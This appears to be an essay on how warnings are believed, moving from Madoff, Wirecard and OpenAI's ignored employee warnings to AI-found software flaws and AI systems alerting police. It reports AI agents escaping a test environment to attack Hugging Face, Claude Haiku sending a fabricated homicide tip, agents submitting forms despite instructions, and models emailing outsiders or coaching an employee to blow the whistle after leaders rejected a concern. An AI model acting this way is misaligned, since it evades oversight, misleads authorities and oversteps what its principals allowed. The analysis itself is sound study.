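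The legal remedy has rarely helped those who pursued it to a decision. Richard Moberly, a law professor, examined the first three years of a 2002 law that protects employees of public companies who report fraud. The federal agency that handles complaints decided 361 cases and found for the employee in 13. On appeal, employees won six of 93. These counts omit settlements, which may have gone better for employees, and some employees may have lost because they missed a deadline or because the law did not cover their jobs. The results would still give little encouragement to a colleague deciding whether to speak up.

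Money has worked better than legal protection. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41% of frauds in health care, where someone who reveals a fraud against the government can claim a share of the money recovered, compared with 14% in industries where such claims are rare. Since 2011 the SEC has also paid people whose information leads to penalties above $1 million. In the year to September 2024 it paid more than $255 million to 47 people. It received almost 25,000 tips that year, but two people sent more than 14,000 of them. We can't work out from these numbers how many tips were right, because awards come years after the tips and the SEC pays nothing for true tips about small frauds.

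### Markopolos and the Madoff fraud

Bernard Madoff, a prominent New York stockbroker, ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, a fraud in which earlier investors receive later investors' money. Harry Markopolos worked for a Boston firm that sold competing investments. When his employer asked him to reproduce Madoff's remarkably steady returns, he concluded that nobody could. He wrote to the SEC in 2000, 2001 and 2005, and sent more material later.

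Markopolos's 2005 letter, titled *The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud*, listed about 30 red flags. Some needed expertise to assess, but others were simple. For example, Madoff claimed to protect his clients' shares with stock-index options, and Markopolos argued that too few of those options existed to cover the amount Madoff was managing.

The SEC's inspector general, David Kotz, investigated after Madoff confessed in December 2008. In his 2009 report, he counted six substantive complaints between 1992 and 2008, which led to three examinations and two investigations. In all five, SEC staff failed to confirm with an outside party that Madoff's trades had happened. In one examination, staff drafted a letter asking another regulator for trading data but did not send it, because they thought the data would take too long to review. In 2006 Madoff gave investigators the number of his account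 at the central depository, and he later told Kotz he had assumed he would be caught. Nobody at the SEC called the depository, whose records could have shown them how few shares he held.

Kotz found no evidence of bribery or improper influence. The staff were inexperienced, and some distrusted Markopolos because he was a competitor rather than an investor or an insider, and might want a reward. His letter had addressed the suspicion about a reward. It said Madoff's returns could come from illegal trading on advance knowledge of customers' orders or from a Ponzi scheme. The SEC could at the time pay a bounty for reports of such trading, but Markopolos called that explanation unlikely. He thought a Ponzi scheme was much more likely, and pointed out that reporting one would earn him nothing.

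The SEC's failed examinations also did harm, because Madoff told prospective investors about them. When the SEC examined his business and brought no case, people outside the agency took this to mean that the business was sound, although the SEC had never checked that the trades existed. Investors lost roughly $18 billion of the money they had put in.

### Wirecard

Wirecard, a German payments company, had something closer to a real certificate, because the accounting firm EY approved its accounts every year for a decade. In 2018 it joined the DAX, the index of Germany's largest listed companies. In January 2019 the Financial Times began publishing allegations that Wirecard staff in Singapore had faked contracts and revenue. Pav Gill, a company lawyer in Singapore, had started an internal investigation in 2018 and been forced out, taking the documents with him.

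On 18 February 2019, the German financial regulator, BaFin, imposed a two-month ban on new bets that Wirecard's share price would fall. It had never done this for a single company before. In April, it filed a criminal complaint against two Financial Times journalists and several investors on suspicion of manipulating the market.

BaFin had some reason to suspect short sellers, who gain from frightening a company's shareholders. In 2008 two men had publicly attacked Wirecard's accounts while hiding that they would profit from a fall in its shares, and German courts later convicted them. But BaFin could have investigated the traders and the accounts at the same time. Many investors read its ban on short selling as official support for Wirecard.

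Again, the deciding check was to ask a third party. Wirecard claimed to hold large sums at a bank in Singapore. According to the Financial Times, EY went years without asking that bank directly and relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee. When auditors pressed for proof in 2020, €1.9 billion turned out not to exist. Wirecard filed for insolvency in June, and prosecutors dropped the case against the journalists that September. BaFin's president lost his job the following year. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of companies such as banks and listed firms.

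The Madoff and Wirecard cases are famous because the outsiders were right, and no one has counted the similar accusations that were wrong. But in both cases, officials looked into the accuser's motives and did not check with a depository or a bank.

### The warnings at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 29 September The New York Times reported that, months before, two employees had emailed top executives with concerns that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. According to the article as it appeared in Business Standard (*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, 2026), executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company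 added no safeguards.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri responded that the company takes every security concern seriously, has internal channels for reporting concerns, and acts immediately on flaws that outside researchers find. He also acknowledged that the company needed to move faster and said it had slowed some development work. These remarks come from 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), a Chinese account of the article. In that account, he does not dispute the emails.

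The reporters saw the messages, so there is good evidence that the employees warned executives. It is less clear whether the monitoring the employees wanted would have prevented the break-in, or how many other worries executives were hearing that month. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments, which makes it harder to defend putting the schedule first. In this case, a release date was enough to outweigh the warning without any certificate being involved.

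Outside researchers who reported flaws to OpenAI also had trouble. The security firm Hacktron told the company in July about a way into its systems, and OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, first scorned the lengths the researchers had gone to. He later apologized, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September Patrick Wardle, of the nonprofit Objective-See Foundation, reported a flaw that could expose a ChatGPT user's private conversations. According to 凤凰网, his report sat in the official queue until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, who responded promptly. OpenAI fixed the flaw and paid his team $500.

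OpenAI employees had been complaining about security since before ChatGPT's release in 2022, according to five people cited in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). The employees told leaders and the board that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain the company's secrets fairly easily. For example, anyone with access to its code could see details of many unrelated projects. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted stores.

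In October, federal agents charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, and former employees said they weren't surprised. The charge only loosely confirms their warnings, since tighter limits on code would not have kept the device out of the room. The engineer also allegedly used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' dealings with Saudi Arabia, which is closer to their complaint. AsiaOne reports that in August, before the device became known, OpenAI reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security.

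The published emails are already a legal risk. On the day the article appeared, the AI critic Gary Marcus predicted that its headline would be "Exhibit One" if anyone sued OpenAI over its agents (Marcus, 2026, *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*). A company lawyer could conclude that executives should act on such emails, or that employees should stop sending them.

OpenAI then dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Balesni believes it was for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. Korbak said he was told it was for how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI said the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires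 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Outsiders can't tell from the published statements who is right. The researchers feared that the way OpenAI talked about their dismissals had already made colleagues less willing to disagree openly, which could happen even if the company's account is accurate.

California has tried to protect people who give such warnings and to ensure that company leaders hear them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) named whistleblower protection as a key way to learn what AI companies know about their own systems. A state law passed later that year protects employees who assess catastrophic risks. It also requires the largest developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and to share those reports with officers and directors at least every quarter. A similar rule would have required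 Boeing to share with its board any warnings its engineers made through such a channel.

### When the sender has nothing to lose

An AI system has no salary, career or reputation among colleagues, so an employer can't silence it by threatening them. Laws against retaliation don't protect it, because they cover people. Its developer can retrain it or switch it off, and an organization that dislikes its warnings can stop using it without justifying the decision to a court. The SEC's awards also go to people, so the incentive that seems to work best on employees has no direct equivalent for an AI.

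Unlike the AI, an employee who forwards its warning about the wall panels to her director can lose her job over it, though she may have legal protection if she does. The director can also question her about the warning.

When a warning doesn't come from a person, recipients lose a clue to how sure the sender is. Gill risked his career and Markopolos feared for his life, which suggested that they were sure. An AI agent that writes "I am taking a great risk by telling you this" gives the recipient no such evidence. But personal risk was never a very good clue. Retaliation discourages a careful accountant with a mortgage at least as much as a reckless one with savings, and the SEC dismissed Markopolos even though he was plainly taking risks.

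Fear also keeps the number of warnings down. Employees who expect to suffer for speaking up will mostly keep quiet about their weaker suspicions, and about some of their strong ones. An AI system without that fear could report hazards that frightened employees would have left unmentioned, but also many that don't exist. Two people sent the SEC more than half of the tips it received in one year, and an AI agent could send as many in an afternoon.

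Even a warning from an AI can give the recipient knowledge of a risk. If an employee asks a chatbot about the panels and it answers that the certificate covers a different product, the company may have a stored record of that answer, which a court could order it to produce. A jury might well ask why nobody checked. The company's lawyers could respond by having someone check credible warnings, or by having a filter delete all warnings before anyone reads them.

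When an AI gives the warning, the pressure that employers put on employees may shift to the AI's developer, which can lose customers and be sued. Wirecard's critics faced a criminal complaint and Gill lost his job, but a company annoyed by an AI's warnings would only have to tell the developer that it was switching to a product that gives fewer warnings.

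## What happened when AI began reporting software flaws

AI systems can send far more warnings than employees who fear losing their jobs, and in software they already have. Since 2025, maintainers of widely used programs have received thousands of reports of security flaws found with AI. Most maintainers did not ask for these reports, but many record them, including the wrong ones. They can often find out within hours whether a report is right. Software is therefore the largest real test of AI-generated warnings so far. It is also a favourable one, because maintainers expect strangers to report flaws and have set up channels for receiving the reports.

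### How a flaw report leads to a fix

Much of the world's software is open source, so anyone can read its code. Someone who finds a security flaw in an open-source program normally reports it privately to the maintainers, who are often volunteers. The maintainers try to reproduce the flaw, decide how serious it is and write a fix, called a patch. They then release a new version, which protects users only once they install it, and publish a notice, usually with a number from a shared catalogue of flaws called CVE.

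In this practice, called coordinated disclosure, the finder keeps the flaw private for a limited time. By convention this lasts until 90 days have passed or until about 45 days after a patch appears, whichever comes first, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). A maintainer who ignores a report therefore knows that the flaw may become public anyway, which puts more pressure on her than a tenant can put on a landlord.

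A good report includes a reproducer, a small program that triggers the flaw. The maintainer can confirm the flaw is real by running the reproducer on her own copy of the software, so she doesn't have to trust the sender.

A reproducer can prove that a bug exists without showing that it matters. The maintainers of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, fixed a reported bug in December 2025. They declined to list it as a security flaw because it could cause harm only in very unlikely circumstances. Both sides accepted from the start that the bug was real, but the person who had reported it appealed to MITRE, the American nonprofit that oversees the CVE catalogue. Stenberg, who founded and still leads curl, had to explain the decision three times before MITRE agreed with him in June 2026.

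### False reports to curl

Stenberg estimates that curl runs in thirty billion installations, including in phones, cars and televisions. In 2019 the project began paying rewards for security flaws through HackerOne, a website that handles such reports. By July 2025 it had paid more than $90,000 for 81 genuine flaws. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) complained that by then about 20% of the year's reports were "AI slop", plausible text about flaws that did not exist, and that only about 5% of all reports had turned out to be genuine.

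Each report took three or four members of the security team between half an hour and three hours each. With 5% of reports identifying a genuine flaw, the team spent 30 to 240 hours of work for each one found. Some team members had only about three hours a week for curl.

According to the Linux news site LWN, Stenberg tried several filters. A form asked whether reporters had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Banned users could open a new account the next day. Naming and shaming people worked better, though not well enough. Stenberg also considered a refundable fee, like the tenant's deposit discussed earlier, but he thought it would be hostile for a project that tries to be open, and curl had no way to handle the money.

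The shaming nearly kept some true warnings from reaching curl. Joshua Rogers, a security researcher, told the Swedish electronics magazine etn.se that he could see real bugs in curl's code but at first hesitated to report them for fear of being wrong and ending up in the "hall of shame".

The project gave up on rewards at the end of January 2026, as Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, announced.

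### Reports that were right

Accurate AI reports had started to arrive while many false ones were still coming in. On 11 August 2025, Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches for unknown flaws, led to a report of a real flaw in curl. Stenberg (2025), in *A new breed of analyzers*, calls it the first accurate report to curl that seemed to involve AI, although he could not tell how much of the work people had done. The fix was released about a month later.

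After Rogers sent some accurate reports, Stenberg asked for the rest of his list unreviewed and offered to sort through it himself. Rogers then sent more than 200 possible problems, found mostly with an AI tool called ZeroPath, and the maintainers made about 50 fixes from the list. More lists followed from Rogers and from Stanislav Fort of the security company Aisle. By 17 October the team had worked through 809 issues and fixed about 15% of them, according to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*.

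So in the same few months, curl received worthless AI reports and excellent ones. A rule against AI reports would have stopped both.

From March 2026, the false reports largely disappeared. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) puts the share of reports that identified genuine security flaws at 15% to 16%, back to its 2024 level, before AI reports became a problem. In May he counted more than one report a day.

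| Reports to curl | Volume | Security flaws | Ordinary bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | About 2 a week | About 5% | Not published |
| Spring 2026 | More than 7 a week by May | 15–16% | About 43% |
| One Anthropic scan, November 2026 | 45 at once | 11% | 80% |

Better reports made more work because every genuine flaw needs a patch, a test and a public notice. If 5% of reports are genuine, two reports a week produce one flaw every ten weeks. At 15%, seven reports a week produce about one flaw a week. Reports had also become very long. In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg (2026) describes spending almost all his days on them and says his wife worried about his working hours for the first time.

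### The Linux kernel

The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most web servers and Android phones, saw the same change. In 2025 Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, estimated that the kernel's security team received about one hallucinated AI report a week, according to LWN's *Quote of the week* (2025). By March 2026 he found AI reports useful but could not explain what had changed, according to Vaughan-Nichols's interview with him in The Register, *Linux Maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman Says AI Tools Now Useful, Finding Real Bugs* (2026).

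Willison (2026) reproduces a comment by Willy Tarreau, who also deals with kernel security reports. Tarreau wrote that the team had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier, about ten a week over the previous year, and five to ten a day in early 2026. Most reports were now correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers.

Better AI tools probably explain most of the improvement at curl, because the kernel's security team also saw an improvement and had no reward scheme to end. Maintainers of more than 20 other projects, including Firefox and Python, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they had seen the same trend. Ending the rewards seemed to reduce the number of reports to curl for a few weeks, but the project switched reporting systems at the same time.

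The Linux kernel team's main complaint in 2026 was duplicate reports. In May, Linux creator Linus Torvalds called the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people were using the same tools to find the same flaws, Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* (2026) reports. Several duplicates often arrived on the same day.

Duplicate reports from the same tool add little evidence that a flaw is real, but they show that an attacker with that tool could find it too, which is a reason to respond quickly.

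Under new kernel guidelines, people should treat flaws they find with AI as public knowledge and report them to the maintainer responsible for that part of the code. Reports must be concise and include a reproducer the sender has verified, according to Tom's Hardware. According to the guidelines, most bugs sent to the security team are ordinary ones that the sender mistook for security flaws. Torvalds asked people to write a patch as well.

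By September the number of catalogued flaws fixed in each kernel release was approaching 2,000, up from about 500, according to *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026). Kernel developers give catalogue numbers to almost any bug that might affect security, and faster discovery raises the count even if the code is no worse, so the increase does not mean Linux had become four times more dangerous.

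### What AI developers found and sent

In late 2024 Google announced that its AI agent Big Sleep had found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. SQLite's developers fixed it the day they heard about it. In August 2025 Google announced a first batch of 20 flaws that Big Sleep had found in open-source software. The agent found and reproduced each one by itself, and a person checked the reports before they went out. Google withheld the details until developers could fix the flaws, so the announcement doesn't show how many of the 20 reports they accepted.

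In February 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found over 500 flaws in open-source programs. In April it started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partner organizations early access to a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, so they could search their own software for flaws. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and hired six outside security firms to reproduce findings and write reports on the real ones.

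The table combines Anthropic's May update, the dashboard figures that Openwall (2026) recorded on the same date, and the November version of the dashboard from Anthropic (2026).

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by people | 1,752, all rated serious by the model | 6,376 |
| Judged real | 1,587 (91%) | 6,009 (94%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
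| Reported without the outside check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Answered by maintainers | Not given | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the existing backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. The real backlog is smaller, because some reports are wrong or too minor to fix, and Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release without a notice.

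In May, Anthropic reported that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. But maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported by then, so this average presumably leaves out the slow cases.

Outsiders have questioned Anthropic's figures. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined Anthropic's public ledger of findings around the start of September for VulnCheck, a security company that sells data on software flaws. Anthropic had withdrawn 245 entries, more than the 202 marked as fixed. Its dashboard showed 421 patches at the time. In 18 cases, maintainers had fixed the flaw before Anthropic reported it. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, had earlier objected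 that Anthropic was withholding details and asking people to trust it.

The ledger partly addresses this objection. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code that is calculated from the details but reveals nothing about them. When it later publishes the details, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that nobody has altered them. A matching code can show what Anthropic knew and when, but not whether it was right.

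### Anthropic's reports to curl

Curl provides an independent check on Anthropic's claims because Stenberg publishes his team's verdicts. In May 2026 someone with access to Mythos Preview scanned curl's code and sent him the report, which listed five "confirmed" security flaws. The team agreed with one, which was minor. Stenberg concluded that the publicity about the model was mostly marketing, but he praised the report's descriptions of about twenty ordinary bugs.

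The report also stated that the scan had found no memory-safety flaws, a class of error that can let an attacker take over a program. On 15 September Luna Tong of Anthropic, using a newer scanning service, reported a memory-safety flaw. It was the first in curl since 2023 that the team rated high severity, though Stenberg thought a successful attack unlikely. Tong's report included a complete reproducer, and the team confirmed the flaw within hours. The fix came out 29 days later, in a release the team had brought forward. Stenberg's *curl 8.23.0* reports 23 other security fixes in the same version.

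The May scan had missed the flaw, unless somebody had introduced it during the summer. An AI's all-clear is also an assessment, so recipients should ask the same questions about it as they would about a certificate.

The curl project then asked to join the scanning service, so the reports that followed were solicited. On 5 November it received an automated email listing 45 alleged security flaws. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that five were security flaws, 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs at all. The remaining one was so wrong that the suggested repair would have created the flaw it warned about.

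Anthropic's 94% and curl's 11% measure different things. The outside firms count a finding as valid if the bug is real, even if somebody has already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. By roughly that standard, 41 of the 45 reports to curl were valid, or 91%. The AI was usually right that there was a problem, but it usually overstated the severity. Recipients should therefore take its factual claims seriously and largely ignore its severity ratings. Stenberg notes that human reporters are bad at judging severity too.

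### Disbelieved, or believed and still waiting

Most of the reports that curl's team rejected in 2025 deserved rejection, but by late 2026 the team's problem was a lack of time. It rejected four of the 45 findings from November and accepted 41, of which 11 were still waiting for a fix when Stenberg wrote about them. The ledger that Garrity examined listed 2,096 flaws that had been reported to maintainers and had no confirmed fix, more than eight times the number withdrawn. Some of those maintainers may have privately decided that the reports were wrong, but several had told Anthropic that they were badly overstretched, and some had asked it to slow down.

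As of November, 29% of Anthropic's reports had received no answer. The dashboard doesn't show whether maintainers had dismissed these reports or never opened them. Still, 71% had received a response, while recipients opened only about 6% of the reports that researchers emailed to website owners in 2016.

Organizations with paid staff repaired flaws much faster. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find 271 flaws that it fixed in a single version of Firefox. Businesses using another Anthropic product patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this largely to the businesses working on their own code. In August, Anthropic committed $35 million in credits to open-source security, including money for patching, according to TNW (2026).

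Volunteers have resented rich companies sending them work. In late 2025 the developers of FFmpeg, which processes video for much of the internet, fixed a flaw that Google's Big Sleep had found in code for playing video from a 1995 computer game. They then complained publicly that Google should send patches or money with its reports.

In July 2026, curl's maintainers refused all security reports except those from customers with support contracts. Stenberg (2026) judged the break possibly their best decision in a long time. When it ended, he knew of no attack that had resulted, though it was too early to be sure. If Tong had tried to report September's serious flaw on 1 July, the report would have waited 33 days. Since 26 October, curl has handled less serious flaws in public so that more people can help, though this also gives attackers slightly longer to look at them.

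### Flaws in audited and certified products

Curl has no formal safety certificate, but outsiders have officially audited its code five times, most recently Aisle with its AI tools. When a stranger reports a flaw, the team runs the reproducer instead of replying with the latest audit. Stenberg says audits prove quality only "to some extent", and Aisle found 35 of curl's published flaws, so the team could not easily mistake an audit for proof that the code was safe.

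AI has also found serious flaws in well-regarded security software, including one in the encryption library wolfSSL that its developers patched. However, the best-documented warnings that conflicted with a formal certificate came from human researchers.

In January 2010 the German company SySS showed that it could open encrypted USB drives sold by Kingston, SanDisk and Verbatim without the password. The drives were certified under FIPS 140-2, a US government standard for encryption. Kingston recalled its drives, and the other two companies issued software updates. NIST, the US agency that issues the certificates, said the fault seemed to lie in the software that authorized decryption, which was outside the part it had certified. It said it would consider whether to change its process. NIST may well have been right about the fault, but customers could reasonably have expected a certified drive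 to stay locked.

In 2024 Thomas Roche of the French company NinjaLab found a flaw in Infineon security chips, which Yubico used in its physical login keys. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 certification evaluations at the highest levels. Yubico had already switched its newer keys to different software, but it could not update the older keys it had sold. Infineon had written a patch, but as far as Roche knew, the patch had not yet passed a certification evaluation. Certification can therefore delay a repair even when the manufacturer accepts the warning.

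In both cases the manufacturers accepted the flaw, because the researchers had demonstrated it on the certified product itself.

### What made the reports credible

Nobody has run an experiment that separates the effects of a reproducer, a human check, a patch and a good record. The evidence is strongest for the reproducer, since both curl and the kernel team ask for one, and when curl received one for its most serious flaw in three years, it confirmed the flaw within hours.

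The value of human checking is less clear. Anthropic does not publish separate repair rates for reports that outside firms checked and reports they did not, and 41 of the 45 unchecked findings sent to curl were real. Checking may matter most for senders with no track record. Curl accepted long, unreviewed lists from Rogers and Aisle because their accurate reports had earned its trust.

A proposed patch saves time even when it is imperfect. Some of the patches in November's batch were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. Stenberg now asks that a person explain the problem in a few sentences in the first paragraph, partly to prove that the sender understands it.

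| Source of credibility | For a building | For a company's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| A test the recipient can repeat | Yes, but a burn test covers only the piece that burns | Rarely for an outsider, though an auditor can ask the bank |
| A check by a competent person before sending | Yes, if an engineer can get inside | Only from published figures or leaked documents |
| A proposed repair | Yes, but new panels cost far more than a patch | No, because someone must first find the true figures |
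| A record of accuracy | Seldom, since most complaints and their outcomes stay private | For some journalists and short sellers |

Two properties of software make warnings about it easier to verify, and better writing can't supply them in other fields. Every copy of a given version contains the same code, so a flaw demonstrated in one copy usually exists in all of them, whereas one roll of scaffold netting may burn and the next may not. Outsiders can also examine all of an open-source program without permission. A tenant can't see behind the wall panels, and an AI that reads Wirecard's published accounts can't check its bank account, so either can only propose a test for someone else to carry out.

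## What happens when AI systems alert the authorities

AI systems and the companies that run them now send police and child-protection agencies reports about events that cannot be reproduced. A software maintainer can confirm a bug by running code that triggers it, but a police officer who reads that someone was on a certain street on a certain night has to question the witness, look for another record of the event, or decide how far to trust the source.

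### The false homicide tip

During a test, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a tip that wasn't based on anything it had observed. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) quotes the tip from Anthropic's report. The model took the street name from the police web page, which did not describe a suspect, so nobody could have matched "the description" in the tip. The model also asked the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields blank.

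Anthropic's explanation is that Claude "appears to have only been producing example content for the task", according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). This is plausible, because in a related test, models that were supposed to fill in forms and stop before the last step submitted several of them by mistake. Anthropic's agents also sent the State Department 20 incomplete visa applications. But Novaknown objects that a tip box has no way to separate example content from testimony.

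The tip entered the department's records, but the email that should have alerted staff went to spam. The department credited its human-review safeguards with limiting the damage. But no one reviewed the tip, so the incident doesn't show whether a detective would have recognized it as false. Brinsa (2026), in *Safe, as They See It*, credits the spam filter, which seems fairer. We don't know what triggered the filter, and it couldn't check whether the sighting was real. A similar message sent late at night by a frightened neighbour who didn't give her name might have gone to the same folder. The form lets people leave identifying fields blank for good reason, since witnesses to a murder are often afraid.

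A detective reading the tip could have noticed that it asked for a reply but gave no address, and that the page had no description. Either would be a reason for doubt, but real witnesses forget to fill in boxes, and one might have read a description in a newspaper.

Anthropic's record of the test settled the matter. Anthropic shut down the testing on the day it found the tip in that record, but took another nine days to tell the police. It said it had told them as soon as its technical review was complete. The police called the overall delay unacceptable, and those nine days are especially hard to defend, because nobody needed a technical review to know that there was no witness. If the tip had reached detectives, they could have spent those days looking for a witness who did not exist. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that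 its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

### Tests in which models report wrongdoing

The model in Philadelphia had no evidence of anything, but researchers have also tested what AI agents do when they come across evidence of a crime.

Anthropic drew attention to AI systems alerting the authorities in 2025, when it published test results for Claude Opus 4. Given email access and told to act boldly on its values, the model sometimes wrote to regulators, police or journalists about apparent fraud. The technology site BGR quotes Anthropic's warning that such a model could make mistakes if users gave it incomplete or misleading information. Other developers' models behaved similarly. DeepSeek's R1 also wrote to outsiders when the programmer Simon Willison ran a version of the test with a fictional drug company.

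Kushal Agrawal and colleagues studied the behaviour more systematically in *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025). They gave agents ordinary office tasks and tools, placed evidence of staged misconduct among the material, and did not ask the agents to report anything. How often the agents reported the misconduct varied widely between model families. Reporting rose substantially when the instructions encouraged the agent to act morally. It fell when the task was more complex, and when the agent had more tools and a detailed workflow to follow.

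One test of AI models defines whistleblowing broadly. As *Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out, the definition covers unapproved emails to a government official, a journalist or the company's own compliance staff, as well as saving incriminating messages somewhere the agent should not. A high rate in such a test therefore doesn't mean that a model would call the police that often.

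The same evidence leads an agent to file a report under one set of instructions but not under another, so the recipient can't tell how much a report means without knowing the agent's instructions. An agent told to act boldly might report more real frauds and also more innocent accounting errors. Tests with staged misconduct measure only the hit rate. To calculate a likelihood ratio, researchers also need the false-alarm rate from matching scenarios in which the documents look odd but nobody has done anything wrong.

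In a later simulation by researchers in an Anthropic fellowship programme, Claude gave a less direct warning. According to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026), Claude reported an apparent cover-up to a company's leaders, and a simulated version of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reviewed the evidence and rejected the concern. Claude then helped an employee challenge the decision and coached her on how to blow the whistle. The lead researcher, Aengus Lynch, called this "clearly an example of AI out of control", even if the motives were ethical.

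If that happened in a real company, the regulator would receive a letter from a human employee and might never learn that an AI had suggested it. The regulator could then think that the employee had reached her conclusion independently.

### Whether machines should be able to blow the whistle

Slavkovik and colleagues argue that AI agents should be able to report wrongdoing by the companies that make or run them. Their main reason is that these companies know far more than their users about what a product does. For example, websites ask visitors for permission to collect data, and researchers have found some that collect it even when the visitor refuses. A program inside the consent system could detect this and report it to the company. If nothing changed, it could report it to an auditor, and eventually to users and regulators.

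There are several objections to having AI systems alert the authorities. Companies would have to pay for a feature that exposes them, and an attacker might use the reporting function to extract secrets. It is also unclear who would be liable for a wrongful report, or whether the European Union's whistleblower protection covers an engineer who builds a machine to do the reporting.

They are much more cautious about machines that report their users. The literature they discuss includes examples of a smart speaker that overhears a terrorist plot and a smart house that calls the police after detecting marijuana smoke in a teenager's room. They favour very strong privacy in the home and treat any report about a user as an exception to confidentiality, with no claim to the protection that whistleblowers get.

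To keep machine whistleblowing from becoming what they call "random snitching", they propose that an institution protect a report only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The report breaks a duty of secrecy, and the sender had privileged access to what it discloses.
- It alleges serious wrongdoing by the company that made or deployed the system.
- It goes through an approved channel, starting with the company's own compliance staff. It can go straight to an independent auditor or a regulator only if the matter is urgent.
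- It is coherent, and no highly reliable evidence contradicts it.

The Philadelphia tip would fail at once, since the model had no inside knowledge of the murder. But the last condition could let false claims through, because an invented claim can be coherent without any evidence, and there may be nothing on file to contradict it. A true warning could also fail the condition. If the institution counted a certificate as highly reliable evidence, it would treat any report that contradicted the certificate as an unauthorized disclosure and refuse to protect it, including warnings like those from the residents of Wang Fuk Court.

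Anthropic's published rules are stricter. Its constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, says that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders could in principle be justified once other options have run out. For now, though, Claude is told to basically rule this out unless somebody with the authority to approve it has done so. Anthropic's reasons are that Claude's judgment isn't yet good enough, that mistakes could do serious harm, and that society has no arrangements for handling such reports. Claude can still object, refuse to help or use an authorized reporting channel. Anthropic acknowledges that this departs from what an exemplary human professional might do.

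A rule that AI models report concerns only to the people they work for seems right while nobody knows the false-alarm rate. But if a model finds proof of a dangerous fraud, the only people it alerts may be the ones committing it. The rule also would not have prevented the Philadelphia tip, because the model was filling in a form rather than deciding to report a crime.

The rule restricts the model but not the company, and Anthropic has itself reported a user to the police. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it uses software to send conversations about harming others to human reviewers, who may refer a case to the police if they find an imminent threat of serious physical harm. OpenAI said it did not refer cases of self-harm, to protect users' privacy.

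### Automated tips about child abuse

Child-protection agencies have handled reports prompted by software for much longer. When online services become aware of child sexual abuse material, American law requires them to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that passes the reports to police around the world. NCMEC received about 36 million reports in 2023. Many come from programs that recognize copies of known images, and others from classifiers that try to recognize new ones.

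Shelby Grossman, Riana Pfefferkorn and colleagues at Stanford interviewed police officers, technology company employees and staff at the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children for a 2024 report on the center's CyberTipline, which receives reports of online child exploitation. They found the tipline enormously valuable because it leads police to children who are being abused. But officers had more reports than they could investigate and struggled to identify the urgent ones. Two reports could look equally minor even though only one would lead to someone who was abusing a child.

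Many of the reports lacked basic information. Companies often did not tick a box showing whether an employee had looked at the file. If nobody had, NCMEC could not open it, and American police might need a warrant to do so. Human review catches mistakes, and it can also determine whether police may look at the evidence straight away.

Police forces outside the United States have counted how many of these reports they can use. Ireland's police received 4,192 referrals from NCMEC in 2020, according to figures obtained by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties. The police confirmed that 852 (20%) involved child abuse material, found that at least 471 (11%) did not, and could act on 409 (10%). Germany's federal police received about 206,000 such reports in 2024 and judged 48% of them not criminally relevant under German law. Not all of these were software errors, because an image can break a company's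 rules or American law without breaking German law.

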